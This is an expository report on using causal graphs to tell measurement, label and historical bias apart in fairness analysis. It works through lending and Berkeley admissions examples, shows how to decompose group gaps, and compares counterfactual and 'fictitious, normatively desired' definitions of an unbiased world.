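# Causal Graphs of Unfairness: Telling Measurement, Label and Historical Bias Apart and Choosing a Correction

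## How a causal graph separates measurement, label and historical bias

Lenders, employers and courts use statistical models that learn from past records to predict, for instance, whether a loan applicant will repay. If those records put a group of people at a disadvantage, a model trained on them will usually do the same. The disadvantage can come from measurement bias, label bias or historical bias. In measurement bias, the records misstate what the applicants are like. In label bias, the records describe the applicants correctly but contain unfair judgments of who was a good borrower. In historical bias, every field is accurate, but earlier discrimination has left the group with worse jobs, so its members really do repay less often.

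In each case the model may give the group fewer favourable predictions, and comparing approval rates will not reveal why. The remedy depends on the reason, since correcting the employment field, for example, helps only if the field is wrong. The possible explanations differ in where group membership enters the process that produced the data, so analysts can use a causal graph to show which one they believe.

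### Graphs, probability tables and interventions

A lender knows two things about each past applicant, A and X, and wants to predict a third, Y. A is the sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity on which the lender should not discriminate, with A=1 for the disadvantaged group and A=0 for everyone else. X is a feature, with X=1 if the applicant has steady work and X=0 if not. Y is the outcome, called the "label" when it serves as training data, with Y=1 if the applicant repays and Y=0 if they default. Ŷ is the model's prediction of Y.

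A causal graph is a diagram of such variables. An arrow means that one variable directly influences another, and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. If steady work (X) helps people repay (Y), the graph contains X → Y, and X is a "parent" of Y. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption, and often a stronger one than drawing it. An analyst who draws no arrow from group membership (A) to Y assumes that A affects repayment only through other variables in the graph, if at all.

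Each variable has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. If repayment (Y) has steady work (X) as its only parent, its table might show that 80% of applicants with steady work repay and 30% of those without it do. Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, call a graph with such tables a causal Bayesian network when its arrows represent how the data arose. Multiplying the tables together gives the probability of any combination of values. If 60% of applicants have steady work, the overall repayment rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6.

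An intervention changes one variable from outside. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, describe it as deleting every arrow that points into the variable and fixing its value, while the rest of the graph stays as it was. This differs from observing the value. Suppose a clerk copies each applicant's employment status onto a form. Applicants whose form reads "steady" repay more often, because the form mostly reflects the work they do. But if the clerk typed "steady" on every form, nobody would become more likely to repay, because the graph has arrows from actual employment status to both the form and repayment, but none from the form to repayment.

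If the lender sees only the form, real work is an unobserved variable, meaning that it belongs in the graph but has no column in the data. Unobserved variables matter here because the values a fair model should learn from are usually missing from the data.

### What fairness criteria leave open

Most definitions of fairness in machine learning make no use of a graph. Two of them recur throughout the field. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires equal rates of favourable predictions in both groups:

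P(Ŷ=1 | A=1) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=0).

Equalised odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, requires equal rates among people with the same outcome:

P(Ŷ=1 | A=1, Y=y) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=0, Y=y), for y=0 and for y=1.

In the lending case, the chance of approval must be the same across groups among applicants who would repay, and also among those who would default.

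Each criterion can mislead if the analyst misunderstands where the data came from. Equalised odds measures errors against the recorded label, so a model that reproduces every label always satisfies it, even if the labels are unfair and the model reproduces that unfairness. Chiappa and Isaac make this point about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were recorded as not having reoffended, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as medium or high risk. The argument that followed was largely about which error rates should be equal. But the data recorded arrests or convictions, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Chiappa and Isaac conclude that equal error rates were the wrong test for such data.

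Statistical parity avoids that problem because it needs no labels, but it counts every difference between groups as a fault. *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Hinnefeld, Mammo and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of breast cancer, where a model that predicted equal rates for men and women would be wrong.

One experiment suggests that trying more metrics does not help much in separating label bias from real differences between groups. The researchers took about 130,000 people, each with a score for how likely they were to sign up for a state agency's services, and treated the scores as the truth. They then biased the labels by counting white people as positive from a score of 0.3 and black people only from 0.7. In the version where the true rates differed between the groups, all six metrics they tried found substantial bias in the undistorted data, and most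 barely changed when the label bias was added. The experiment used only one dataset, and the "true" scores came from an earlier model. Still, the metrics could not distinguish the genuine part of a gap from the part caused by label bias, and there is no reason to think they could with another dataset.

Kilbertus and colleagues prove a more general result about "observational" criteria, which are those that one can compute from the joint distribution of the sensitive attribute, the features, the outcome and the prediction. Both criteria above are observational. No such criterion can determine in general whether the sensitive attribute reaches a prediction by a route that the analyst has not accepted as legitimate. The proof uses two scenarios from Hardt, Price and Srebro that have different causal graphs but yield identical data. The data match exactly only if influences cancel out in a special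 way, but Kilbertus and colleagues argue that this is less unusual than it sounds once people start designing predictors. The analyst needs assumptions about how the data arose to tell such scenarios apart.

### The three graphs

In *ProbLog4Fairness*, Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) draw one small graph for each kind of bias. A plain letter stands for a variable's value in the unbiased world, the unobserved situation against which they want to judge a model. A tilde marks the value found in the data, after a biasing mechanism has acted on it. This mechanism is a process described by probabilities that depend on A. Unless they state otherwise, they assume that the unbiased X and Y do not depend on A.

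Label bias has the graph

X → Y, Y → Ỹ ← A.

In label bias, the features are accurate. Steady work influences whether the applicant would repay (Y), which is unobserved. Y and group membership both influence the label in the file. This happens when a lender's labels are the decisions of loan officers, some of whom reject applicants because of their ethnicity.

For two-valued variables, four flip rates describe the whole mechanism: the probability that a 1 becomes a 0 and the probability that a 0 becomes a 1, each for both groups. In one example from Adriaensen and colleagues, 10% of the people from a poor neighbourhood who could repay a loan are rejected because of bias, and the other three flip rates are zero. Mary lives there and can repay, so she gets her loan with probability 0.9. John can also repay but lives elsewhere, so he is certain to get his.

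The graph has no arrow from X to Ỹ, so the flip depends only on the true label and the group. *How to be fair?* (2024), a study of label and selection bias, makes the same assumption explicitly. The assumption is convenient but sometimes doubtful. If an officer distrusts applicants from one group mainly when they are self-employed, for example, the flip also depends on X, and the analyst has to add the arrow.

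Measurement bias has the graph

X → Y, X → X̃ ← A.

In measurement bias, the outcome is recorded correctly but a feature is not. Adriaensen and colleagues mention a lender who uses "days worked in the past three years" as a stand-in for job stability. Women who took maternity leave score lower on this measure than their actual job stability warrants. Whether they repay depends on their actual job stability, X, but the lender only sees the recorded measure, X̃.

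Historical bias has the graph

X → X̃ ← A, X̃ → Ỹ.

Here X̃ is the work an applicant actually has, and Ỹ is whether they actually repay. X is the work they would have had if nobody had discriminated against their group. Discrimination closes off jobs, and lacking a job leads to defaults. The lender records employment and repayment correctly, so even a careful audit of the file would find no mistake.

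The graphs for measurement bias and historical bias are easy to confuse because both contain X → X̃ ← A, but repayment depends on the hidden X under measurement bias and on X̃ under historical bias. An analyst can choose between them by asking whether changing X̃ would change the outcome. If the lender amends the file so that maternity leave counts as days worked, no borrower's chance of repaying changes, which fits measurement bias. If an employer gives steady work to someone who was unfairly refused it, that person's chance of repaying does change, which fits historical bias.

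Real data may well contain several of these mechanisms at once, and an analyst can combine the graphs to represent them. The three graphs also leave out some mechanisms, notably selection bias, where group and outcome affect who appears in the data.

### How the idea developed

Calders and Verwer (2010), in *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*, wanted predictions independent of the sensitive attribute when the labels came from discriminatory decisions. One of their three methods was an early use of a hidden fair label. It added an unobserved variable to represent the unbiased label and estimated it by expectation maximisation, which alternates between guessing the hidden values and refitting the model to the guesses. Their naive Bayes classifier treats the features as unrelated to one another once the label is known. Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck (2020), in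 *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions*, later dropped that restriction. In their model, the recorded label depends on the hidden fair label and the sensitive attribute, as in the label bias graph above, and the fair label is assumed to be independent of the sensitive attribute.

Explicitly causal work on fairness increased in 2017. Kilbertus and colleagues proposed that researchers ask what they were willing to assume about how the data were generated, rather than which fairness criterion was right. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, defined discrimination as an effect of the sensitive attribute on the outcome along certain causal pathways. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, required that a person's prediction be the same as if their sensitive attribute had been different.

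Kusner and colleagues also gave an early example of historical bias in a causal graph about loans. In their graph, employment depends on the applicant's qualifications, the sensitive attribute and whether the person hiring is prejudiced, and default depends on employment. The lender measures real defaults without error, but predicting them perfectly would still violate counterfactual fairness, because some applicants who defaulted would have had a job and repaid had they belonged to the other group.

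In 2018, Hinnefeld and colleagues sorted dataset faults by causal origin into label bias and "sample bias", their name for selection bias. A year later, Chiappa and Isaac gave a general formulation in which a dataset is unfair if its graph contains an unfair causal path from A to the features or the outcome. Which paths count as unfair is an ethical question that may be impossible to settle from the data.

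With Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Bias on Demand*, the graphs turned into a machine for producing biased data. Their equation for a person's resources, such as salary, is

R = −βA + N,

where N is random variation between people and β sets the strength of the historical bias. For measurement bias they leave R alone and give the model a proxy, P = R − β′A + noise, with a separate strength β′. Setting a strength to zero switches the corresponding bias off. There is no separate variable for what R would have been without discrimination, although N plays that part: when β is zero, R equals N.

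Adriaensen and colleagues based their synthetic data on this generator and replaced the subtractions with flips of two-valued variables. Their larger change was to use the description of how bias enters the data to correct for it. They gave the unbiased value its own node in the graph and wrote each mechanism as a short program in ProbLog, a language for logical rules with probabilities attached. They then used the programs in training, so that a classifier could learn to predict unbiased labels from biased data. They present this as a way to avoid choosing a fairness criterion, but it seems to replace that choice with another, since someone still has to decide what the unbiased world looks like.

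### The same names for different things

These papers name the biases differently. Baumann and colleagues call a bias historical if it affects the phenomenon itself and a measurement bias if it affects only the data about the phenomenon. Either kind can affect a feature or the target, their word for the outcome. Adriaensen and colleagues use three names for the resulting four combinations.

| What happens | Baumann and colleagues | Adriaensen and colleagues |
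|---|---|---|
| The recorded feature is a biased stand-in for the real one | Measurement bias on the feature | Measurement bias |
| Discrimination has changed the real feature | Historical bias on the feature | Historical bias |
| The recorded outcome is a biased stand-in for the real one | Measurement bias on the target | Label bias |
| The real outcome depends directly on A | Historical bias on the target | Label bias |

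Adriaensen and colleagues merge the last two rows, arguing that they are equivalent in Baumann's equations. This is nearly right for the shape of the data. For members of the disadvantaged group, the generator in both rows subtracts a fixed amount from the score that decides the label, and the only difference is some extra noise in the stand-in. But the equations have separate variables for the real outcome and its stand-in, and the distinction matters to a lender. If only the stand-in is biased, recovering the label as it was before the bias gives a better forecast of who will repay. If the bias has changed the real outcome, the recovered label forecasts who would have repaid without the bias. The lender may have good moral reasons to want that forecast, but it will not match the actual repayments.

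A case can be hard to classify even within the scheme of Baumann and colleagues. *Investigating Bias with a Synthetic Data Generator* (Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the same work, discusses a model trained on loan officers' past decisions instead of actual repayments and classifies it as historical bias on the target. It could equally be classified as measurement bias on the target, with the decisions as a biased proxy for repayment. The choice depends on whether the model is meant to predict the decision or the repayment. Adriaensen and colleagues treat discriminating loan officers as the standard case of label bias.

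Other papers define these terms differently. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, use "measurement bias" for features and labels that are badly chosen or badly measured. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, write "target variable bias" and note that statisticians and epidemiologists call it differential outcome measurement bias. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) divides "label bias" into a "construct gap", where the label was never meant to capture the quantity of interest, and "label measurement bias", where it was, but its errors differ between groups. Definitions still differed in 2025, when Adriaensen and colleagues published theirs and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* repeated those of Baumann and colleagues.

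The rest of this report uses the names from Adriaensen and colleagues because each one corresponds to a single graph. In other papers, it is safer to identify the bias by the arrow that leaves A than by its name.

### A lending example with fixed numbers

The following example compares the mechanisms using numbers invented for easy arithmetic. A lender has applicants from two groups of equal size. In a world without bias, 60% of each group have steady work. Among those with steady work, 80% repay, and among those without it, 30% do, so 60% of each group repay overall.

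Three distortions then act on the group A=1, one at a time. Under label bias, loan officers mark as bad 40% of the applicants who would repay, whether or not they have steady work. Under measurement bias, the file lists one third of the steady workers as lacking steady work, but their repayment doesn't change. Under historical bias, employers deny steady work to one third of the people who would otherwise have had it. Those people then repay at the same 30% rate as others without steady work. This assumes that the job itself causes the difference in repayment, rather than some quality of the people who tend to get jobs.

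| | Label bias | Measurement bias | Historical bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | X → Y, Y → Ỹ ← A | X → Y, X → X̃ ← A | X → X̃ ← A, X̃ → Ỹ |
| Flip rate from 1 to 0 in group A=1 | 40%, on the label | One third, on recorded work | One third, on real work |
| Every other flip rate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The lender's file | A, X, Ỹ | A, X̃, Y | A, X̃, Ỹ |
| Unobserved | Y | X | X, and the repayment that would have followed from it |

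In this example, the biases don't affect group A=0, and no error favours anyone. Actual lending data would be messier in both respects. Measurement bias and historical bias deliberately use the same rate of one third, so the employment column looks exactly the same under both and only its relation to repayment differs.

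## Deciding what the sensitive attribute stands for and which of its effects are unfair

In the lending example, A is 1 or 0, and the distortion that depends on it is unfair by construction. With real data, an analyst has to decide what A represents about a person, and then which of its effects count as discrimination.

### What A refers to

A lender's column for A could record how applicants describe themselves, how a loan officer perceived them, or how they answered whatever question an old form asked. These usually agree but have different effects. An officer who distrusts an ethnic group reacts to a surname or an accent, so in the label bias graph the arrow into the label should start from perceived ethnicity. For historical bias, how schools and employers treated the applicant years earlier matters more than the officer's impression.

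A recorded attribute can be a poor stand-in for what it is meant to represent. German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, has no separate column for sex. Álvarez (2026), in *Implementing Causal Perception*, follows earlier researchers in deriving sex from a "personal status" field that mixes it with marital status. Differences between women and men in these data may therefore partly reflect differences in marital status.

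Analysts usually draw the sensitive attribute A with no arrows pointing into it, as if it were fixed at birth. This assumption is doubtful for religion. In the US General Social Survey, roughly 20% to 40% of respondents changed their reported religion at least once within four years. If education leads some people to give up their religion, the graph needs an arrow from education to religion. An analyst who reverses that arrow will count some of education's influence on hiring as an effect of religion.

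A can also combine several attributes. If each attribute has two values, two flip rates per group make four rates for one attribute, eight for ethnicity and sex, and sixteen for ethnicity, sex and age. Each added attribute means that each rate is estimated from fewer people. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that in such small groups, common fairness metrics often flag violations that are only noise. Ferrara proposes significance tests that adapt to the size of the group and show when it is too small to reveal a disparity. Merging groups gives steadier estimates, but it can hide a bias that affects only black women, for example.

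The model needs A even if the lender may not use it in decisions. Under label bias in the lending example, 60% of one group and 36% of the other have good labels, or 48% overall. Without the column for A, the lender sees only the 48% and cannot tell which bad labels are suspect. Deleting the column also does not make the decisions blind to A, because other features act as proxies for it. One of Ferrara's checks, which also requires A, trains a second model to guess people's group from explanations of the first model's decisions. If the second model beats chance, the first treats the groups differently. A lender can keep A for training and testing and withhold it when deciding on applications.

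### The Berkeley admissions

In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the 8,442 men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the 4,321 women. In the six largest departments, the rates were 44% and 30%. The gap mostly disappears within departments, although the combined rates look like discrimination by admissions committees. Four of the six departments admitted women at a higher rate than men, and the other two admitted men at a higher rate, by three and four percentage points. The largest difference was in department A, which admitted 82% of its 108 female applicants and 62% of its 825 male applicants.

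The overall gap arose because women applied to departments that rejected most applicants. About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to the two departments with the highest admission rates. Peter Bickel and two colleagues, who published the analysis in 1975, concluded that the committees had been fair on the whole and attributed the gap to upbringing and earlier education, which steered women towards crowded fields.

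Chiappa and Isaac draw a graph for a college admission case. Sex (A), department (D) and qualifications all have arrows into admission (Y), and A also has an arrow into D. The direct path A → Y, which they call certainly unfair, means that the college treats two people with the same qualifications and choice of department differently because of their sex.

The path A → D → Y, from gender through department to admission, could be fair or unfair. If women preferred certain departments, the college could reasonably say that it wasn't responsible for the result. If society had discouraged women from applying to the others, the path would be unfair, though the college might not be at fault. If the college had lowered admission rates in departments because women chose them, it would be at fault, and the unfair step would be D → Y rather than A → D. All three explanations fit the same admission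 figures, so the analyst has to find out why women applied where they did.

The US Supreme Court faced the same question in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, argued in 1970, in which a company required a high school diploma for its better-paid jobs. Race affected access to these jobs through education, much as sex affected admission through department. The Court found that the requirement harmed minority applicants and served no business need, so the indirect path counted as discrimination.

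The Berkeley figures do not establish whether there is a direct path from sex to admission either, because they contain no measure of qualifications. If the women who applied to male-dominated departments were better qualified than the men, equal admission rates there could be a sign of discrimination.

### Splitting a gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts

*The Causal Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) defines a mediator as a variable on a path between a cause and its outcome, such as department, and a confounder as a variable that affects both the cause and the outcome. A "direct effect" of A on Y runs along the arrow A → Y, and an "indirect effect" runs through mediators. A "spurious effect" is an association that comes from confounders, so despite its name it is not an effect of A.

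Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, show how to divide a gap between groups into these parts. This variation on the lending example contains all of them. Suppose that group A=1 is younger on average because of past migration, and that young people have worse repayment records.

- The chance of a good record is 30%, plus 50 points for steady work, minus 10 points for being young and minus 6 points for belonging to group A=1.
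- Steady work is held by 60% of group A=0 and 40% of group A=1, at every age.
- Young people make up 20% of group A=0 and 50% of group A=1.

The share of good records is then 30 + 30 − 2 = 58% in group A=0 and 30 + 20 − 5 − 6 = 39% in group A=1. The calculation starts from 39% and changes one thing at a time until it reaches 58%.

| Group A=1 | Good records | Change |
|---|---|---|
| As it is | 39% | |
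| Without the 6-point penalty | 45% | 6 points, direct |
| And with steady work as common as in group A=0 | 55% | 10 points, indirect |
| And with the ages of group A=0 | 58% | 3 points, spurious |

In general, let X stand for the mediators and Z for the confounders. Let r(d, m, c) be the rate of good outcomes when the direct arrow works as it does for group d, the mediators are distributed as in group m and the confounders as in group c:

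r(d, m, c) = Σ P(Y=1 | A=d, X=x, Z=z) × P(X=x | A=m, Z=z) × P(Z=z | A=c),

where the sum runs over all values x and z. The gap is then

r(0,0,0) − r(1,1,1) = [r(0,1,1) − r(1,1,1)] + [r(0,0,1) − r(0,1,1)] + [r(0,0,0) − r(0,0,1)].

The brackets hold the direct, indirect and spurious parts, in that order. The intermediate terms cancel, so the parts always add up to the gap. Plečko and Bareinboim also prove that each part is zero if the graph has no path of that kind. So if the direct part isn't zero, there must be an arrow from A to Y, as long as the rest of the graph is right.

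The Berkeley figures contain no confounders, so only the first two parts remain. If each of the six departments had admitted women at the rate it admitted men, about 30% of the women would have been admitted, the same share as actually were. The direct part is therefore close to zero, and choice of department accounts for the whole 14-point gap.

This result depends on the order of the steps. If women had instead spread their applications across departments as men did, and each department had kept its own rate for women, about 51% of the women would have been admitted, compared with 44% of the men. The direct part then favours women by 7 points, and choice of department lowers their rate by 21. The two orders give different results mainly because department A strongly favoured women but had few female applicants, so its rate for women gets little weight unless women are assumed to apply as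 men did. The order makes no difference in the lending calculation, because the influences there are additive. An analyst who reports a split should say which group it started from.

An average can also hide discrimination that runs in opposite directions in different groups. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a company that is 20 percentage points less likely to hire young women than young men, and 20 points less likely to hire older men than older women. With equal numbers of young and older applicants, the average direct effect is zero. The discrimination appears only when the analyst looks at each age group separately, or at the women alone, who in this example are more often young.

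The formula also requires data on every common cause of the mediators and the outcome. For example, the statistician William Kruskal discussed with Bickel the possibility that an applicant's home state influenced both the choice of department and the decision. If it did, comparing men and women within a department would not isolate the direct effect.

### Extending the split to language models

An ordinary prediction model uses applicants' real features and predicts only the outcome. A language model that writes about a person may also generate their education and income. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) extends the split to such models by replacing real data with generated data in stages. The model first generates only the outcome for real people, then the mediators as well, and finally everything. Comparing the stages shows which of the model's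 assumptions changes which effect.

In one test, a language model is given a person's race, sex and age and prompted to write a story that mentions their education, income and whether they smoke marijuana every month. A second language model then extracts these details. Plečko compared the results with three American surveys from 2023, using 8,192 people from each. The surveys covered monthly marijuana use by race, diabetes diagnoses by race, and earning less than $50,000 a year by sex. The ten models tested were open-weight, with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

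Of the real effects that put the disadvantaged group in a worse position, the models exaggerated 15% to 44% and reversed 7% to 44%, depending on the model. For example, the direct effect of belonging to a minority in the survey data was to lower the likelihood of using marijuana by 3.8 percentage points. When Google's Gemma 3 27B supplied the mediators and the outcome, the direct effect was instead to raise it by 4.3 points, which fits a stereotype.

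Not all the errors went against minorities. In the diabetes survey, belonging to a minority raised the chance of a diagnosis by 5.7 percentage points directly and by 2.7 points through education, income, weight and exercise. When Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B generated all the data, both effects reversed, to −1.8 and −6.3 points. Models from the same developer had no more similar biases than models from different developers, although a test of only ten models could easily have missed a moderate similarity.

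These rates may not hold for larger models, and they depend on the graph Plečko drew for each survey. Plečko also notes that a language model can infer a cause from its effect, such as someone's sex from their salary, and the method does not cover this.

### What a direct effect can mean

The diabetes survey records diagnoses, not the disease itself. The split could therefore give the same direct effect of 5.7 points either because more members of minorities have diabetes than their age, income and weight would suggest, or because doctors test them more often.

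The lending example has the same ambiguity. Under label bias, both groups have the same work, but 36% of group A=1 have good labels, compared with 60% of the other group, so the whole gap of 24 points is direct. Biased loan officers caused this gap, but the lender would see the same figures if the labels were right and members of group A=1 defaulted more often, perhaps because they had less family wealth to fall back on. Correcting the labels would improve the forecast of repayment only if the officers' bias caused the gap.

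"Direct" only means that no variable in the graph lies between A and Y. If the lender added a column for family wealth, the direct effect in the second case would become indirect. Similarly, in Chiappa and Isaac's graph of the COMPAS data, the direct arrow from race to recorded reoffending stands for an unobserved variable, the neighbourhood.

Measurement bias can make an analysis show effects that do not exist. In the lending example, 60% of each group repays, but the file lists only 40% of group A=1 as having steady work. An analyst who trusts the file would expect 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 50% of them to repay. Because of this faulty column, the analyst would split the zero gap between the groups into an indirect effect of 10 points against group A=1 and a direct effect of 10 points in its favour.

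### Whether sex or race can change alone

All these calculations treat A as separate from its effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that sex and race are not separate in this way. They dispute "modularity", the assumption that one can change or remove one mechanism in a graph while everything else stays the same. In the Berkeley graph, modularity means that deleting the arrow from sex to department would not change what sex is.

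They compare this with religion. Holding certain beliefs and following certain practices is part of being a member of a religion, not a result of it. They think the same holds for sex as a social category. If being a woman in a given society partly consists in facing certain expectations about study and careers, those expectations are not effects of a separate thing called sex, and removing them would change the category itself. The graph would then have no separate node A to switch, and "the effect of sex through choice of department" would have no clear meaning.

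One reply is to intervene on perceived status instead. A researcher can change what employers believe about an applicant's race by sending them identical CVs under different names, then compare the responses. This suits label bias well, since a prejudiced loan officer also reacts to perceived race. But the researcher still has to decide which names and other details signal a race, and that requires some view of what race is. The method also covers only one decision at a time, so it cannot capture earlier discrimination that shaped an applicant's schooling and career.

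Another reply is to intervene only on features downstream of A. Kilbertus and colleagues define one of their criteria through interventions on a proxy for A rather than on A itself. The second Berkeley calculation can also be read this way, since it estimates how many women would have been admitted if they had applied to the same departments as men, without changing anyone's sex. Some methods for correcting historical bias use the same idea when they adjust a person's features while keeping their rank within their group. These interventions are clearer, but using them still assumes that the other mechanisms would stay the same. If several hundred more women had applied to department A, for example, it would probably have had to lower its admission rates.

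Plečko and Bareinboim acknowledge that nobody expects to set a protected attribute by intervention, but argue that its effects are still well defined once someone has specified the causal model. This answers the complaint that the experiment is impossible, but not Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's doubt that a correct model with a separate node for sex exists.

The objection seems strongest against indirect effects and against questions about what would have happened to a woman if she had been a man. It is weaker against the biasing mechanisms in the lending example. An analyst who says that officers reject 40% of the good borrowers in one group needs to know whom the officers place in that group, but not what its members would be like if they belonged to another.

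### Two graphs for the same applicants

Even people who accept such graphs may draw different ones. Álvarez built two simulated loan officers from the German Credit data. Their graphs both link sex, age, finances and the requested loan to credit risk, and differ only in that the second has no direct arrow from sex to credit risk. Álvarez fitted both models to 700 applicants. Each model then approved any of the other 300 whose predicted chance of being a good risk was at least 70%.

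| | With the arrow | Without the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Women approved | 24% | 43.8% |
| Men approved | 83.3% | 60.8% |
| Difference | 59.4 points | 17.0 points |
| Accuracy of ranking (0.5 is chance) | 0.563 | 0.555 |

The two officers disagreed on 65 of the 300 applicants (21.7%), and the causal effect of sex on approval had opposite signs for them. Treating every applicant as female instead of male lowered the approval rate by 45 percentage points with the arrow and raised it by almost 10 without it.

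The size of the disagreement is partly due to the setup. Both models are barely better than chance, and their predictions lie close together. The 70% threshold is also the share of good risks in the data, so a shift of a few points moves many people across it. More accurate models might disagree about fewer applicants.

The data are little help in choosing between the graphs. The two models rank applicants about equally well. In the first, the estimated weight of the arrow is 0.383, almost exactly two standard errors above zero, so the evidence for the arrow is borderline. Stronger evidence would still not show whether women in the data were worse risks or someone had judged them unfairly. Álvarez treats a preference for the second officer as a moral judgement about which model should be the reference.

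## Specifying the unbiased world

In the historical bias example, employers turned some people away because of their group, and the lender's file correctly lists those people as lacking steady work. In a labour market without discrimination, all of them would have had steady work, so the file is wrong about them by that standard. Whether a record is biased therefore depends on the world it is compared with, and the analyst has to specify that world.

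A description of the unbiased world is partly factual and partly a moral choice. Of every 100 people in group A=1, the file lists 60 as lacking steady work. Under measurement bias, 20 of the 60 actually have it, while under historical bias, 20 would have had it without discrimination. In both cases, the corrected repayment rate is (20 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.3) / 60, or about 47%. Under measurement bias, 47% of these people actually repay, and the lender could check this by telephoning employers and waiting for the loans to fall due. Under historical bias, only 30% repay, and 47% is the rate in a world without that discrimination, which nobody will observe. A study of hiring might estimate how many jobs discrimination cost the group, but it could not establish that a lender ought to treat applicants as if they had those jobs.

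### True traits, records and decisions

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes a decision using three "spaces". The construct space contains the true traits one would like to base the decision on, such as a college applicant's perseverance. The observed space contains the available records, such as the applicant's answers to a questionnaire about perseverance. The decision space contains the resulting decisions. Since nobody can observe the construct space, any claim that a decision is fair relies on an assumption about it.

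Two possible assumptions about how records relate to people's true traits are called "worldviews". "What you see is what you get" assumes that the records accurately reflect the true traits. "We're all equal" assumes that the groups are practically alike in their true traits, so a large gap in the records must come from the way the records arose. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) writes these assumptions about the outcome as Ỹ = Y and Y ⊥ A, respectively, where Ỹ is the recorded outcome, Y is the true outcome, A is group membership, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

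Each worldview justifies a different policy. If the records are accurate, treating people with similar records alike also treats similar people alike, although a yes-or-no decision will always separate some nearly identical applicants at the cut-off. If the groups are alike, approving them at similar rates does not discriminate. Both assumptions are false when biased records exaggerate a real difference between the groups. Equal approval rates would then be unfair to the group with the better true traits, and trusting the records would be unfair to the other group.

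The construct space also depends on which point in a person's life it describes. Friedler and colleagues point out that a college could select for ability at the time of application or for potential at birth. Suppose a bad school has held an applicant back. A low test score is then accurate if the college wants ability at application, but it reflects historical bias if the college wants potential at birth.

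Friedler and colleagues use "we're all equal" for two positions, that the groups really are alike and that one should treat them as if they were, because the mathematics is the same. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, separate the two. They add a "potential space" for what people could have become, and call whatever makes actual ability differ from potential "life's bias". In an example they take from Reuben Binns, women have worse repayment records than men. One possible explanation is that lenders let men pay late without recording it, in which case women are just as able to repay. Another is that women are more often single parents and find it harder to repay. The groups may have equal potential in both cases, but they have equal ability only in the first.

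Not all of life's bias is unjust. On some philosophical views, parents who read bedtime stories to their children don't wrong anyone, even if the habit is more common in some cultures and raises test scores there. Hertweck and colleagues also consider a genetic disease that is more common in one population. Spending more on screening that population is unequal treatment, but it seems just, and a world without it would be worse. So an analyst who removes every influence of group membership may remove some that were not unjust.

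*How to be fair?* uses the name "We're All Equal" for a different assumption, Y ⊥ A | X, which means that the label is independent of A among people with the same features. The historical bias data satisfy this assumption, since steady workers repay at 80% in both groups and everyone else at 30%. But the data violate the assumption that Friedler and colleagues call by the same name, because 60% of one group repays and 50% of the other.

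### Three ways to take A out

Researchers have proposed at least three ways to construct the comparison. We can try each one on the historical bias graph, X → X̃ ← A, X̃ → Ỹ, using an applicant from group A=1 who lacks steady work.

**Counterfactual fairness changes the person's group and leaves the world as it is.** Kusner and colleagues calculate the result in three steps. "Abduction" infers the hidden background from what the lender knows: there is a one-third chance that employers refused this applicant a job because of their group. "Action" sets A to 0. "Prediction" then runs the rest of the graph with the new value. The applicant now has steady work with probability one third and repays with probability 1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.3, or 47%. A model is counterfactually fair if its predictions have the same distribution before and after the switch:

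P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | X̃=x, A=a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | X̃=x, A=a),

where the subscript A←a′ means "if A had been a′".

**The FiND world keeps the person's group and removes its effects.** *What is Fairness?* (Bothmann, Peters and Bischl, 2025) proposes a "fictitious, normatively desired" world in which the sensitive attribute has no causal effects. On this graph, that would mean deleting the arrow from A to X̃. The applicant still belongs to group A=1, but employers no longer treat them differently because of it, and the chance of repayment is again 47%.

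Deleting an arrow does not fully specify the unbiased world. The probability of steady work was 60% in one group and 40% in the other, and it must now be the same in both. The lending example uses 60%, because discrimination there takes jobs from group A=1 without giving them to group A=0. If the number of jobs were fixed, and every job refused to group A=1 went to someone in group A=0, the fair probability would be 50%, and 55% of each group would repay. A has no effect in either world, but in the second the lender would have to treat some members of group A=0 as if they lacked jobs that they have.

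**The hidden-variable world restores the values that existed before the bias.** Adriaensen and colleagues judge a model against the hidden X and Y in their graphs. Given the flip rate of one third and the 60% who would have had steady work, the probability that X is 1 for this applicant is one third. The answer is again 47%.

The constructions come apart when the lender considers everyone:

| Applicants | Chance of repayment in reality | After switching the person's group | In the FiND or hidden-variable world |
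|---|---|---|---|
| A=1, steady work | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| A=1, no steady work | 30% | 47% | 47% |
| A=0, steady work | 80% | 63% | 80% |
| A=0, no steady work | 30% | 30% | 30% |
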